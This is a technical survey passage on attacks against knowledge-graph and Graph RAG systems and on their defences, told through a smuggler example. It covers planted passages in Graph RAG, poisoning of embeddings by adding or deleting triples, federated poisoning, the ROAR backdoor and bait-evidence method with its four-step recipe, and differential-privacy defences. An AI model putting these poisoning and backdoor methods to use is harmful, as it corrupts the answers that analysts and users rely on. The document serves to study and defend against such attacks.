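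| Attack | Plain retrieval | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | LightRAG, local | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 79.8% | 40.1% | 10.7% | 33.1% | 45.6% |
| CorruptRAG | 79.9% | 54.1% | 18.7% | 57.8% | 52.4% |
| GRAGPoison | 79.5% | 53.8% | 10.7% | 49.1% | 46.9% |
| KEPo | 79.8% | 72.2% | 31.7% | 65.3% | 61.7% |

Every attack did worse against the graphs, including the two designed for them. Graphs therefore offer some protection against planted documents, but KEPo overcame most of it in local search, the mode an analyst would use to ask about a particular ship. GRAGPoison may have scored low partly because Chen and colleagues rebuilt the attack themselves and planted only one text for each target.

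Even after a false fact enters the graph, it may not change the system's answers. When one system in *RAG Safety* (2025) retrieved planted answers, it adopted them for only about half of the questions.

In a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) compared an attack on text with an attack on relations in a LightRAG system that answered 150 questions about British building regulations. He (2026) predicted that the relation attack would work better. With five planted passages per question, the relation attack succeeded on 22 questions and the text attack on 33. The relation attack borrowed from GRAGPoison but left out the claim of a recent change, which Liang and colleagues had found to be the most effective part of GRAGPoison.

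The thesis by He tested that kind of claim separately, using invented 2026 amendments to three rules, and all 18 answers repeated them. One answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm, then said that an amendment had raised it to 900 mm. Many such answers were scored as correct because they included the true figure, so a low attack success rate can hide misleading answers.

None of these comparisons covers small edits. Wen and colleagues did not test their broken references on plain retrieval, where the model would at least see the edited sentence alongside the sentences around it. The preference for well-connected entities helps a true fact about Vey, who is well known, but not one about a middleman with two links, and an intelligence graph may contain thousands of such people.

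### Defences under attacks designed against them

A defence may work only because the attacker did not expect it. In *DMI-RAG*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) considered attackers who knew their defence in full. The defence trains the answering model on clean and corrupted graphs so that the model learns to cope with false, missing and altered relations. With 30% of the graph corrupted, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, a relative loss of 13.9%, compared with 29.9% for the best competing method.

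Fei and colleagues report that the defence still detected the corruption in three attacks designed against it, but they give no figures for the accuracy of its answers. They also corrupted a ready-made graph, so the results do not show whether the defence can recover from a language model's errors in reading text.

The thesis on building regulations tested three layers of defence during retrieval and answering. The first admits only passages from a list of registered documents and checks that each file is unchanged. The second compares numbers in the graph with a table of correct values, and the third withholds any answer that a separate model cannot confirm from the cited text. The results table covers the relation attack and counts refusals on poisoned questions as wrong answers.

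| Defence | Attack success | Refused, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Document list | 2.3% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Table of values | 16.7% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| List and citation check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |

The bottom row has the lowest attack success, but the system was nearly useless. The document list did much better. It excluded the planted passages because nobody had registered them, without judging whether any passage was true.

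That also limits what the tests with informed attackers can show. The thesis describes three versions of the attack, each designed against one layer, and none succeeded against the full defence because the list removed every planted passage regardless of its wording. With only the citation check switched on, the version designed against it did not do measurably better than the ordinary attack. But each attacker had only one try, without feedback from the checker, and a determined adversary would keep trying.

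The list also missed some planted claims because it filtered passages after LightRAG had built the graph. By then, a language model had already copied those claims into the descriptions of entities and relations. In two cases where the thesis recorded everything the answering model received, the false claim was in those descriptions every time, although the filter had removed the planted passages. An organisation therefore has to check documents before building the graph, and rebuild the affected descriptions if it later rejects a document.

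A government publishes the official text of building regulations, so an organisation can register that text and detect any later edit. An intelligence agency could protect its own archive in this way, but not the foreign newspapers and company registers it collects from. Registering Vey's article would show only that the text had not changed since the agency collected it.

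## False facts that mislead prediction and reasoning over a graph

A false triple can do harm even if nobody ever retrieves it. It shifts the embedding of any model trained on the graph, so an attacker can use it to hide or promote a fact that the triple does not mention.

### Moving an entity with a few triples

The agency does not know that Vey controls a warehouse firm, but link prediction could suggest it. In the earlier TransE example, Vey plus "controls" was at (1, 1) and the firm was 0.78 away at (1.6, 1.5), perhaps close enough to appear on an analyst's list of leads. Vey wants to increase that distance.

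*Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker could do this. The attacker knows the model's vectors and can add or delete a few triples before the next training run. The attack shifts the vectors of entities rather than relations, because a relation appears in far more facts and is harder to shift. Freebase, for example, has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 types of relation.

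The attacker first calculates which way to move Vey to make the unwanted fact less plausible as quickly as possible. In TransE, that is directly away from the firm. Moving half a unit would put Vey plus "controls" at about (0.62, 0.68), which is 1.28 from the firm. The attacker then ranks the possible changes by how much each would help. Leaving out some adjustable weights, the rankings are:

benefit of deleting a triple = plausibility now − plausibility after the move

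benefit of adding a triple = plausibility after the move − plausibility now

The best triples to delete are those that hold Vey in his current position. Larkmoor is 0.1 from the current point and would be 0.57 from the new one, so deleting its triple has a benefit of −0.1 + 0.57 = 0.47. The best triples to add fit the new position. If a bookshop at (0.6, 0.7) is 0.5 from the current point and 0.03 from the new one, adding a false triple in which Vey controls the bookshop also has a benefit of 0.47. Training on the false triple would pull Vey towards the bookshop and away from the warehouse firm. To make a fact look more plausible, the attacker reverses the direction of the move.

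Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 true facts from each of two public graphs, FB15k (general facts) and WN18 (word meanings). The models had not trained on these facts. The table shows how often TransE ranked the correct entity in its top ten.

| Graph | Before | Random additions | Chosen additions | Random deletions | Chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 49% | 46% | 42% | 54% | 37% |
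| WN18 | 70% | 68% | 53% | 71% | 26% |

For each target, the attacker could add eight triples or delete four on FB15k, and add six or delete one on WN18. Deleting one triple did so much damage on WN18 because its entities have fewer facts each. A shell company is also likely to have few recorded facts, so an intelligence graph may be vulnerable to the same attack. But an outsider like Vey can rarely delete anything from the agency's graph, and adding triples was less effective than deleting them.

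Zhang and colleagues also tried changing facts about the neighbours of the target entities. This would be harder to detect, because an analyst who checked every fact about Vey and the warehouse firm would find nothing wrong. The indirect attack took 20 to 60 additions per target and lowered TransE's figures by only two or three percentage points. Random changes sometimes moved the figures by more than that, so the evidence that the indirect attack works is weak.

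### Promoting a rival answer

An attacker can also push a fact down the ranking by promoting a rival. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, do this without adding the rival fact itself. They add other facts from which the model will infer it, using patterns that embeddings learn from the graph:

- With symmetry, a relation holds in both directions. If one man is another's cousin, the second is also the first's cousin.
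- With inversion, one relation is the reverse of another. If Karl owns an account, the account is owned by Karl.
- With composition, two relations in a row imply a third. If Vey controls Larkmoor and Larkmoor owns a ship, Vey controls the ship.

Their example is a bank's fraud detection system, which predicts that Karl is affiliated with Joe, a mobster. The attacker adds triples that connect Karl with Bob, whom nobody suspects, through a composition of relations. The model then no longer predicts Karl's link with Joe.

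Symmetry worked best in the tests. This is easy to explain for DistMult, which multiplies the three vectors of a triple number by number and adds up the products:

score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + …

If DistMult represents the head as (2, 1), the relation as (1, 3) and the tail as (1, 2), the score is 2 + 6 = 8, and swapping the head and tail doesn't change it. Training DistMult on (bakery, controls, Anton Vey) therefore raises the score of (Anton Vey, controls, bakery) by the same amount.

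Bhardwaj and colleagues chose targets that each model had ranked in its top ten before the attack. On WN18RR, a harder version of WN18, the symmetry attack lowered the share of targets ranked first from 85% to 32% for DistMult and from 84% to 24% for ComplEx. The attack had less effect on FB15k-237, where entities have more facts. The researchers measured that effect by mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank of the correct answer, so first place counts as 1 and fourth as 0.25. For ComplEx, the attack lowered it from 0.61 to 0.51, but adding random facts around the same entities also lowered it to 0.54.

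An attacker who chooses the wrong pattern can make the model better at predicting the facts they wanted to hide. Composition attacks on TransE raised the mean reciprocal rank on WN18RR from 0.36 to 0.53, probably because the added patterns helped the model with every fact.

Rules about entity types, like those Palantir's software allows, would block much of the symmetry attack by rejecting a triple in which a bakery controls a person. The attack would still work for relations between entities of the same type, such as the affiliation between two people in the fraud example.

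Later attacks try to use false facts that make more sense. *MaSS* (2023) adds paths of meaningful facts that point to the attacker's conclusion, and does not depend on the type of embedding model. *LLMAtKGE* (Chao, Yu and Xu, 2025) uses a language model to select the triples to attack and explain its choices. An attacker with such a tool would need less expertise.

### Choosing what to corrupt from the scores

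Both Zhang and colleagues and Bhardwaj and colleagues assume an attacker who can see inside the model. The attack in *When Confidence Turns Against You* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's plausibility scores, which can also reveal which triples were in the training data. The attacker sorts the training triples by score, divides them into ten equal groups, and corrupts triples from one group by replacing the head, relation or tail of each with a random alternative. The attack is meant to make the retrained model less accurate in general, so it cannot hide or plant a chosen fact.

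The researchers tested eight embedding methods on five graphs and corrupted 2%, 4% or 6% of the training triples. With 2% corrupted on FB15k-237, the mean reciprocal rank fell by 2.9% to 12.9%, depending on the method, compared with 1.0% to 4.4% when the corrupted triples were chosen at random. The largest drop was 44.5%, for DualE on WN18RR with 6% corrupted, but random corruption also caused a drop of 30.9% there.

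The attack beat random corruption in 115 of the 120 combinations of graph, method and amount. This overstates its advantage, because each figure comes from whichever of ten groups turned out to be the most damaging, and that group would usually beat a single random choice even if the scores were useless. The pattern among the most damaging groups is better evidence. In dense graphs, they tended to have fairly high scores, though often not the highest, perhaps because many other facts support the highest-scoring triples. In sparse graphs, they more often had low scores.

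Memariani and colleagues simulated a service's scores with a model trained on the same graph instead of querying a real service, so their attacker had a full list of the training triples. Corrupting 2% of FB15k-237 also means changing more than 5,000 facts, far more work than adding eight.

Memariani (2025), in the slides *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks*, calls targeted attacks less practical because the attacker has to know the facts and the model in advance. This objection is fair for an open graph that many strangers can edit, but Vey knows exactly which fact he wants to hide and would gain little from making the agency's predictions slightly worse for everyone.

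### Poisoning by a partner

In federated embedding, an attacker can corrupt a partner's predictions without adding false triples to the partner's graph, because the server averages all partners' entity vectors. Suppose an attacker wants an allied service to predict that Ilse Brandt controls Larkmoor. In the service's embedding, Larkmoor is at (1, 1.1), while Brandt plus "controls" is at (3, 2). If there are only two partners, the attacker can send (5, 2.9) as its own vector for Larkmoor. The average is then (3, 2), which equals Brandt plus "controls".

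In practice, the attacker cannot see the victim's relation vectors, and the victim's next round of training will pull Larkmoor back towards its true owner. *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) deals with both problems. The attacker infers which relations the victim's graph contains, then trains a shadow model on poisoned data and uses it to adjust the false vectors sent each round.

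The attack succeeded every time on TransE with WN18RR and hardly affected the accuracy of the model's ordinary predictions. That success rate is a best case, and other combinations of method and graph may be harder to attack.

This kind of poisoning would be difficult to trace because every triple in the victim's graph could be true and have accurate provenance. The victim also receives only averages, so it could not easily tell which partner sent the false numbers, or whether an odd position came from an honest partner's better information.

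### A question as a pattern

Link prediction fills in one missing fact, but an analyst's question often depends on several. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents ROAR (Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations), an attack on systems that use embeddings to answer such questions.

Their example concerns BusyBox, a software package in many routers and cameras. An analyst asks how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks, which flood a service with traffic from many machines. The question contains two known entities, BusyBox and DDoS, and two unknown ones, the malware and its remedy:

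- (BusyBox, targeted by, malware?)
- (DDoS, launched by, malware?)
- (malware?, mitigated by, remedy?)

A program could search the graph for entities that fit all three lines, but the computation grows quickly with the size of the question, and the search fails if the graph lacks one of the facts. Xi and colleagues attacked systems that instead turn the question into a position among the entity vectors and return the nearest entities.

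This takes two operations, each performed by a trained neural network. Projection starts from an entity and a relation, and estimates where the related entities should be. Intersection combines several such estimates into one. In the cyber-threat test, the system used box embeddings, which represent each estimate as a region.

Suppose malware that targets BusyBox should have both coordinates between 0 and 4, and malware that launches DDoS attacks should have its first coordinate between 2 and 6 and its second between 1 and 3. The boxes overlap where the first coordinate is between 2 and 4 and the second is between 1 and 3. Mirai, at (3, 2), is inside the overlap, while Brickerbot, at (1, 3.5), is only in the BusyBox region. A final "mitigated by" projection goes from the overlap to the remedy for Mirai, which is to reset the device's credentials.

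### Planted facts and misleading evidence

ROAR has two versions. In the backdoor version, the attacker wants every question that contains a certain pattern to return a chosen answer. For example, any question about malware that targets BusyBox might return "reset credentials", which doesn't help against Brickerbot. In the version Xi and colleagues call targeted, the attacker accepts any wrong answer.

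The attacker does not see the real graph or the trained model, but has a surrogate graph and knows the general type of embedding. The attack with planted facts has four steps:

1. Train a similar question-answering system on the surrogate graph.
2. Adjust the vectors of BusyBox and its neighbours until questions about BusyBox give the chosen answer.
3. Search for facts that would move the vectors in roughly this way if the system trained on them.
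4. Plant those facts in sources that feed the real graph.

Changing the vectors around BusyBox could also spoil unrelated answers, and somebody might notice. The loss in step 2 therefore has two parts:

loss = average distance from target questions to the chosen answer + λ × average distance from other questions to their correct answers

Suppose λ is 1. One set of vectors puts the target questions 0.2 from the chosen answer and the other questions 0.1 from their correct answers, for a loss of 0.3. Another set puts the target questions 0.1 from the chosen answer but the others 0.5 from their correct answers, for a loss of 0.6. The attacker prefers the first set, which is slightly less effective but much less conspicuous. In the targeted version, the attacker instead favors vectors that put the target questions far from their correct answers.

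In step 3, a candidate fact must have a plausible form, meaning that the graph already contains the same relation between entities of the same categories. (DDoS, launched by, Brickerbot) passes because other malware launches DDoS attacks. The program ranks the candidates by how well they fit the adjusted vectors and keeps the best 100 by default.

The attacker can also influence the question without changing the graph. An analyst's question describes what the malware did, so the attacker can change the question by making the malware do something extra. In another example, an analyst is investigating malware that targets BusyBox and permanently disables devices. The attacker wants the answer to be "reset credentials", which is a remedy for malware called Miori. Miori runs code remotely on victims' machines, so the attacker can make their malware do the same. The analyst will then probably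 mention this behavior, which will move the question closer to Miori and the wrong remedy.

Xi and colleagues call this bait evidence. Checking facts will not expose it, because the malware really does what the analyst reports.

### The cyber-threat test

The main test used a graph of 178,000 entities and 996,000 facts from CVE reports, the ATT&CK catalogue and the US National Vulnerability Database, all public. The pattern in this test involved Google Chrome instead of BusyBox. Some questions asked which vulnerability an attack had exploited, and others asked for a mitigation.

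The table gives HIT@5, the share of questions for which a given answer was among the system's top five. In the backdoor rows, that answer is the attacker's, so a higher figure means a more successful attack. In the targeted rows, it is the correct answer, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Version and question | Before | Planted facts | Bait evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
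| Backdoor, vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Backdoor, mitigation | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Targeted, vulnerability | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Targeted, mitigation | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

HIT@5 fell by at most 0.02 for questions without the pattern, so a team that tested its system's general accuracy would probably see nothing wrong. For comparison, Xi and colleagues adapted two older attacks on link prediction, which raised the attacker's vulnerability answer no higher than 0.12.

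Bait was more effective than planted facts in every row of the table, probably because the attacker can tailor bait to each question but must choose planted facts that work for all of them. The largest effects also depended on bait. With planted facts alone, the system still included the correct vulnerability in its top five answers 72% of the time.

An answer in the top five may not rank first. The mean reciprocal rank of the attacker's vulnerability answer was 0.39 with planted facts and 0.61 with both methods, so it ranked first for at most 39% and 61% of the questions, respectively.

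The researchers removed from the graph the facts needed to answer the test questions, so the system always had to infer the answer. The system might be harder to mislead when it can look the answer up. The chosen mitigation was to download a new release of Chrome, which is usually good advice, so the test shows how far an attacker can control the answer but not that the answer would do damage.

The attack also worked for threats missing from the graph. Xi and colleagues removed a quarter of the known vulnerabilities and asked for mitigations related to them, as an analyst might with a newly discovered flaw. Planted facts and bait together still raised the score of the attacker's answer by 0.64.

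### What the attacker has to know

In these tests, the surrogate graph contained 70% of the real graph's facts. More overlap made little difference, but the attack became much weaker when overlap fell below 50%. For a medical graph and two general ones, that threshold was about 30%.

A cyber-defence team that builds its graph from public databases gives attackers most of what they need. An intelligence graph may be better protected than the percentages indicate, because Xi and colleagues made their surrogates by deleting facts at random, which left every part of the real graph partly visible. Vey's copy would lack the secret facts, so he could not calculate how the triple linking him to Larkmoor would affect the ones he planted.

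Xi and colleagues' attack still had an effect when the attacker guessed the wrong type of model, but a smaller one. The gain for the attacker's vulnerability answer fell from 0.66 to 0.34 with both methods, and from 0.50 to 0.14 with planted facts alone. Their summary describes the attack as transferable between models, which understates how much knowing the type matters.

The combined attack needed only 50 to 100 planted facts and one or two pieces of bait to come close to its best results. A hundred facts are about 0.01% of the cyber-threat graph. The backdoor version did worse with 200 planted facts, possibly because the program selects facts one by one and some of them work against each other.

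Each additional line of evidence in a question made the attack less effective, because the answer had to satisfy another condition. The attack was more effective on questions with longer chains of relations, since each projection adds some error and a long chain restricts the answer less. An analyst can therefore make a question harder to manipulate by adding independent evidence, but only if the attacker did not plant that evidence.

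### Filtering and adversarial training

Xi and colleagues tried removing the facts that fitted worst with the rest of the graph. Removing 10% lowered HIT@5 for ordinary vulnerability questions from 1.00 to 0.93, and removing 30% lowered it to 0.72. Raising the share removed from 10% to 30% reduced the success of planted facts in the backdoor attack by 0.23. The increase had less effect on the combined attack, where the bait made up for some of the lost facts.

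Removing 30% of the graph is a poor trade-off because it deletes about 300,000 facts to catch at most 100 planted ones. The filter also measures fit in much the same way as the attacker does when choosing what to plant, which helps explain why planted facts often survive. An intelligence agency could also lose important discoveries, which often fit badly with what it already knows. The triple linking a respectable businessman to a shell company, reported by one dock worker, could be among the first deleted.

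They also tried adversarial training, training the system on questions that contain bait, paired with the correct answers. This weakened the backdoor version, especially when the training questions contained more pieces of bait than the attacker used. It helped much less against the targeted version, where the attacker can succeed with any wrong answer. It cannot help against planted facts used alone, because the questions in that attack contain no bait.

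### Systems that reason with language models

ROAR's figures do not apply to Graph RAG, so the tests of GRAGPoison and KEPo are a better guide to how often planted facts succeed there. ROAR's planted facts work by moving vectors when the system retrains, and it may take a hundred of them to move BusyBox's vector far enough. In Graph RAG, one false triple can be enough, but only if the retrieval program selects it and the language model relies on it.

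Some systems inherit a graph embedding's vulnerability to manipulation because they use the embedding to choose which triples a language model receives. An attacker who shifts the embedding can keep a true fact from reaching the model, and the model cannot correct for the omission unless it learned the fact elsewhere.

Bait is the part of ROAR most likely to keep working if language models replace embedding-based systems, because it depends on what the analyst observes and includes in the question, whatever system answers it. A language model might ignore the extra behaviour as irrelevant, or it might use it as a clue. Xi and colleagues attacked only systems that reasoned with embeddings, so their experiments don't show which is more likely.

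## Defences against disclosure

A clearance check controls which records a user can retrieve, but it does not remove what a model has already learned from those records. To reduce disclosure through the model, an agency can leave secret information out of the training data, limit how much any one record influences the model, or restrict the model's answers.

### A limit on what one record can change

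Differential privacy limits the influence of each record. It compares two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them contains a certain record. A training program M, which makes some random choices, is differentially private if this holds for every set S of possible results, and also with D and D′ swapped:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for leaks beyond the limit it sets.

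Suppose D contains the triple linking Vey to Larkmoor and D′ does not. With δ = 0, no result of training can be more than e^ε times as likely with the triple as without it. By Bayes' rule, nothing Vey learns from the model can multiply his odds that the agency has the triple by more than e^ε. If he starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that it does, his odds are 1 to 99. At ε = 1 they can rise to 2.7 to 99, or about 2.7%. At ε = 8 they can rise to 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

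| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 4.5 | 90 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits for every attack, including ones not yet invented, and a real attack may fall far short of them. The hypothetical attack that found 90% of a graph's real links and wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs multiplied the odds by 90, so it would be impossible against a model with ε below about 4.5.

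The guarantee also covers anything an attacker does to the finished model, so it still holds if an enemy captures a container holding the model. But Vassilev and colleagues note that it protects the training data and not the model, which an attacker can still copy. They also cite studies in which it failed to hide facts about whole groups of records. For instance, it would not prevent smugglers from learning which signs of smuggling the agency looks for.

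### Clipping, noise and accounting

Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's loss on them. The usual private method, DP-SGD, changes this as follows:

1. It puts each example in the batch at random, with a small fixed probability.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example and clips it, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
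3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the parameters with the result.
4. It adds the privacy loss from this step to a running total, so the developer knows the ε of the finished model.

The only report to mention Larkmoor would probably have a large gradient, because the model predicts it badly. Clipping would therefore shrink its gradient more than a routine report's, and the noise would help to hide what remains.

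The simplest accounting method adds up the ε of every step, and the total soon exceeds any reasonable privacy budget. Better methods account for how random noise partly cancels out over many steps. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (Bobocea and Smith, 2026) uses a related measure, μ, whose squares add up across steps. A hundred steps at μ = 0.1 then give a total of √(100 × 0.01) = 1, whereas simple addition would give 10.

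Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, one of the models in the fine-tuning tests by Noor and colleagues. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 training steps with an average batch of about 518,000 passages. Large batches help because the noise added for privacy does not grow with the number of examples. The resulting ε was at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. When the team prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorised text, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some.

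That guarantee covers one passage at a time. Some documents entered the training data up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate passage. When a secret appears in several records, their budgets add up, so seven copies at ε = 2 give a bound of about 14. An informant's codename at the head of hundreds of reports would have almost no guarantee. The codename might still be safe in practice, since Noor and colleagues extracted nothing after private fine-tuning, even though some details had appeared fifty times.

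An agency can measure actual leakage by planting canaries (invented, easily recognised records) in the training data and testing whether they can be recovered from the model. Vassilev and colleagues recommend such audits because the privacy budgets used in practice are often too large to provide a strong guarantee. The 2020 US census, for example, used ε = 19.61.

### Protecting an edge or a person

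The agency has to decide what counts as one record in a graph. Edge-level privacy compares two graphs that differ by one edge. Node-level privacy compares two graphs that differ by one node and all its edges, so it can protect a whole person.

Suppose the graph has 20 edges for Vey, each protected at ε = 0.5. An outsider who thinks one of these edges has a 1% chance of existing can raise that estimate to at most 1.6%. But the outsider may want to know whether the agency has a file on Vey at all. All 20 edges are evidence of a file, so the bound is 20 × 0.5 = 10, and a 1% estimate could rise to 99.6%.

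To give Vey a bound of 1, the agency would have to protect each edge at ε = 0.05, with about ten times as much noise. Even that would not be enough for someone with more edges. *Node-Private Community Detection in Stochastic Block Models* (2026) points out that changing one node in a graph of n nodes can alter n − 1 edges, so a graph of 1,000 entities would need enough noise to hide 999 edges. *N2E* (2025), which proposes another way to get from edge-level to node-level privacy, concludes that extending edge-level protection this way "always breaks utility in practice".

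Capping the number of edges per person before training may not prevent disclosure, because adding one person to the graph can change which edges the program keeps for many other people, and the noise may not be enough to hide that. Bobocea and Smith solve this by changing how gradients are added up. Their method gives the ordinary sum if nobody exceeds the cap. On any graph, adding or removing one person changes each number in the sum by no more than a fixed amount, which the noise can hide.

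The method was tested on comments about candidates for Wikipedia administrator and on Reddit discussions. It was about as accurate as an earlier method that protects the content of a person's messages but not the list of people they wrote to, which in intelligence work is often the secret. The stronger protection takes much longer to compute, even for a model far smaller than VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters. Training a model with 27,000 parameters on 50,000 Reddit edges took about five hours, compared with nine minutes for the earlier method.

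Bobocea and Smith point out that node-level privacy makes it impossible to predict links reliably from people's identities. This is the main problem for an intelligence graph, and more computing power won't solve it. The trained model has to be nearly the same whether or not Vey is in the graph, so an analyst can hardly use it to find out which companies he controls. Node-level privacy suits a model that learns general patterns, such as how smugglers use shell companies, but not an embedding of named suspects.

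*Differentially Private Link Prediction With Protected Connections* (De and Chakrabarti, 2019) offers a compromise that protects only the pairs marked as sensitive. Its program adjusts the scores of an ordinary link predictor and adds noise to them. An agency could mark the pair Vey and Larkmoor, but it would have to know in advance which links are secret, and unmarked links might still reveal the marked one.

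Edge-level privacy also does little to hide the overall shape of a graph. In *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who knows the nodes and roughly how many edges there are rebuilds the whole graph by ranking pairs of nodes by influence, much as LinkTeller does. The score is the number of correct edges divided by the number of distinct edges across the real and rebuilt graphs, so if each has ten edges and six match, the score is 6/14, or 43%. The best attack scored 100%.

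Six training methods designed to keep edges private either failed to reduce edge leakage much or made the model far less accurate. Fu, Chen and colleagues therefore train on a synthetic graph that contains none of the real edges but produces similar predictions. This greatly reduced leakage and lowered accuracy by at most 0.1%. The basic version has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. The tests covered only models that classify nodes, and hiding edges would be harder in a model whose purpose is to predict them.

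### The cost in accuracy

Private training reduces accuracy only slightly when a model needs only broad patterns. *A Comparative Analysis of Defense Mechanisms Against Model Inversion Attacks* (Vijayan, Gururajan and Chan, 2025) reports 79.5% accuracy on tabular data at ε = 1, close to the result without protection. Accuracy fell to 59.3% at ε = 0.1.

Language models lose more accuracy under differential privacy, because much of their value lies in recalling particular facts. VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. A similar Gemma model trained without it answered 40%, and GPT-2, released in 2019, answered 6%. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma's overall performance to be similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

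In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles that included recent ones about AI, then asked it to write those articles from their titles. The original articles supported 32.9% of the model's claims before any fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With differentially private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model had learned nothing measurable about the new subjects.

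In another test, GPT-2 trained on invented triples, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without protection, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times. The test used only five facts at each frequency and a small, old model, so these thresholds may not apply to modern models.

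The agency wants private training to keep the model from learning the fact in the dock worker's report, since a model that never learned the fact cannot leak it. But Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, and that the models wrote more false statements rather than simply leaving out what they had failed to learn. An analyst who asks such a model who controls Larkmoor might get the name of an innocent businessman.

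Private fine-tuning protects only the data in that stage, and not any secret reports that the base model learned earlier in the ordinary way.

### Fewer and coarser answers

Some defences take less effort because they restrict access to the model's outputs and leave its training unchanged. The owner can round the confidence scores, show only the top few or return only a label, and can limit how many queries each account may make. These measures slow attacks that need precise scores or many queries. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get round query limits. An attacker with a hundred stolen accounts, for example, has a hundred times the query allowance. None of these measures helps against an enemy who has captured the model and can read its scores directly.

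An inversion attack can work from labels alone, as BREP-MI does. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a label-only attack succeeded against 73% of its targets in a face recogniser trained on 1,000 celebrities.

Jin and colleagues propose giving the same answer across a neighbourhood of inputs to hide the label changes that guide such an attack. An input x is protected with radius R and failure probability α if, with probability at least 1 − α, the model gives the same answer for every input at a distance less than R from x. An attacker who sees the answer and has to guess which of two such inputs produced it can be right at most 50% + α/2 of the time, or 50.5% when α is 1%.

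To get this effect, the system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that wins the most votes. The guaranteed radius depends on the amount of noise σ and on how clearly the winner leads:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

p_A is a lower limit on the winner's share of the votes, p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. If the winner has at least 90% and the runner-up at most 10%, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 1.28σ. A narrow win gives a small radius. Using more copies makes the limits more precise.

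The table compares this defence, using 100 noisy copies per query, with DP-SGD and with replacing some labels at random.

| Defence | Recogniser's accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| One answer per neighbourhood, less noise | 98.4% | 21% |
| One answer per neighbourhood, more noise | 81.6% | 8% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
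| Random labels | 95.4% | 71% |

The comparison is not quite fair to differential privacy. To keep the recogniser usable, Jin and colleagues ran DP-SGD with ε between 3 million and 115 million, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. Their own defence had no guarantee in this test either, because the system returned a label even when the vote was too close to establish a radius. They also ran the attack only with its recommended settings, whereas a real attacker could adapt it to the defence.

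In another test, the attacker tried to work out a patient's age from a health prediction. The defence widened the typical range of possible ages from 23.5 to 30 years, but accuracy fell from 100% to 84%. Each answer also took 5,000 runs of the model.

The defence may do little against attacks that use surrogates, such as LOKT, because it isn't meant to stop an attacker from copying the model. The method also seems hard to apply to a question like (Anton Vey, controls, ?), because two companies with similar vectors may have different owners, whereas slightly altered photographs of Vey should get the same answer.

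### Whether the defence worked or the attack failed

An attack's success rate can be low because the model holds little private information or because the attack was badly suited to the model. These two explanations are easy to confuse, as Vijayan and colleagues' comparison of five defences shows. They tested the defences on census and survey data against an attacker who tried to infer attributes such as race from a model's predictions. On the census data, they report that the attack's accuracy fell from 87% to between 46% and 50%, except that one of their two conflicting figures for federated learning is 55%.

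One of the five defences encrypted the data in storage and in transit. This stops a thief from reading files, but an attacker who queries the model still gets the same predictions, so encryption should hardly affect the attack. Yet the attack's accuracy fell to 50%, with an F1 score of 0.33. A program that always gives the same answer would get those scores on a test with two equally common answers. Differential privacy and federated learning had almost the same scores. The attacker's program had most likely stopped distinguishing between cases, so these results are poor evidence for any of the three defences.

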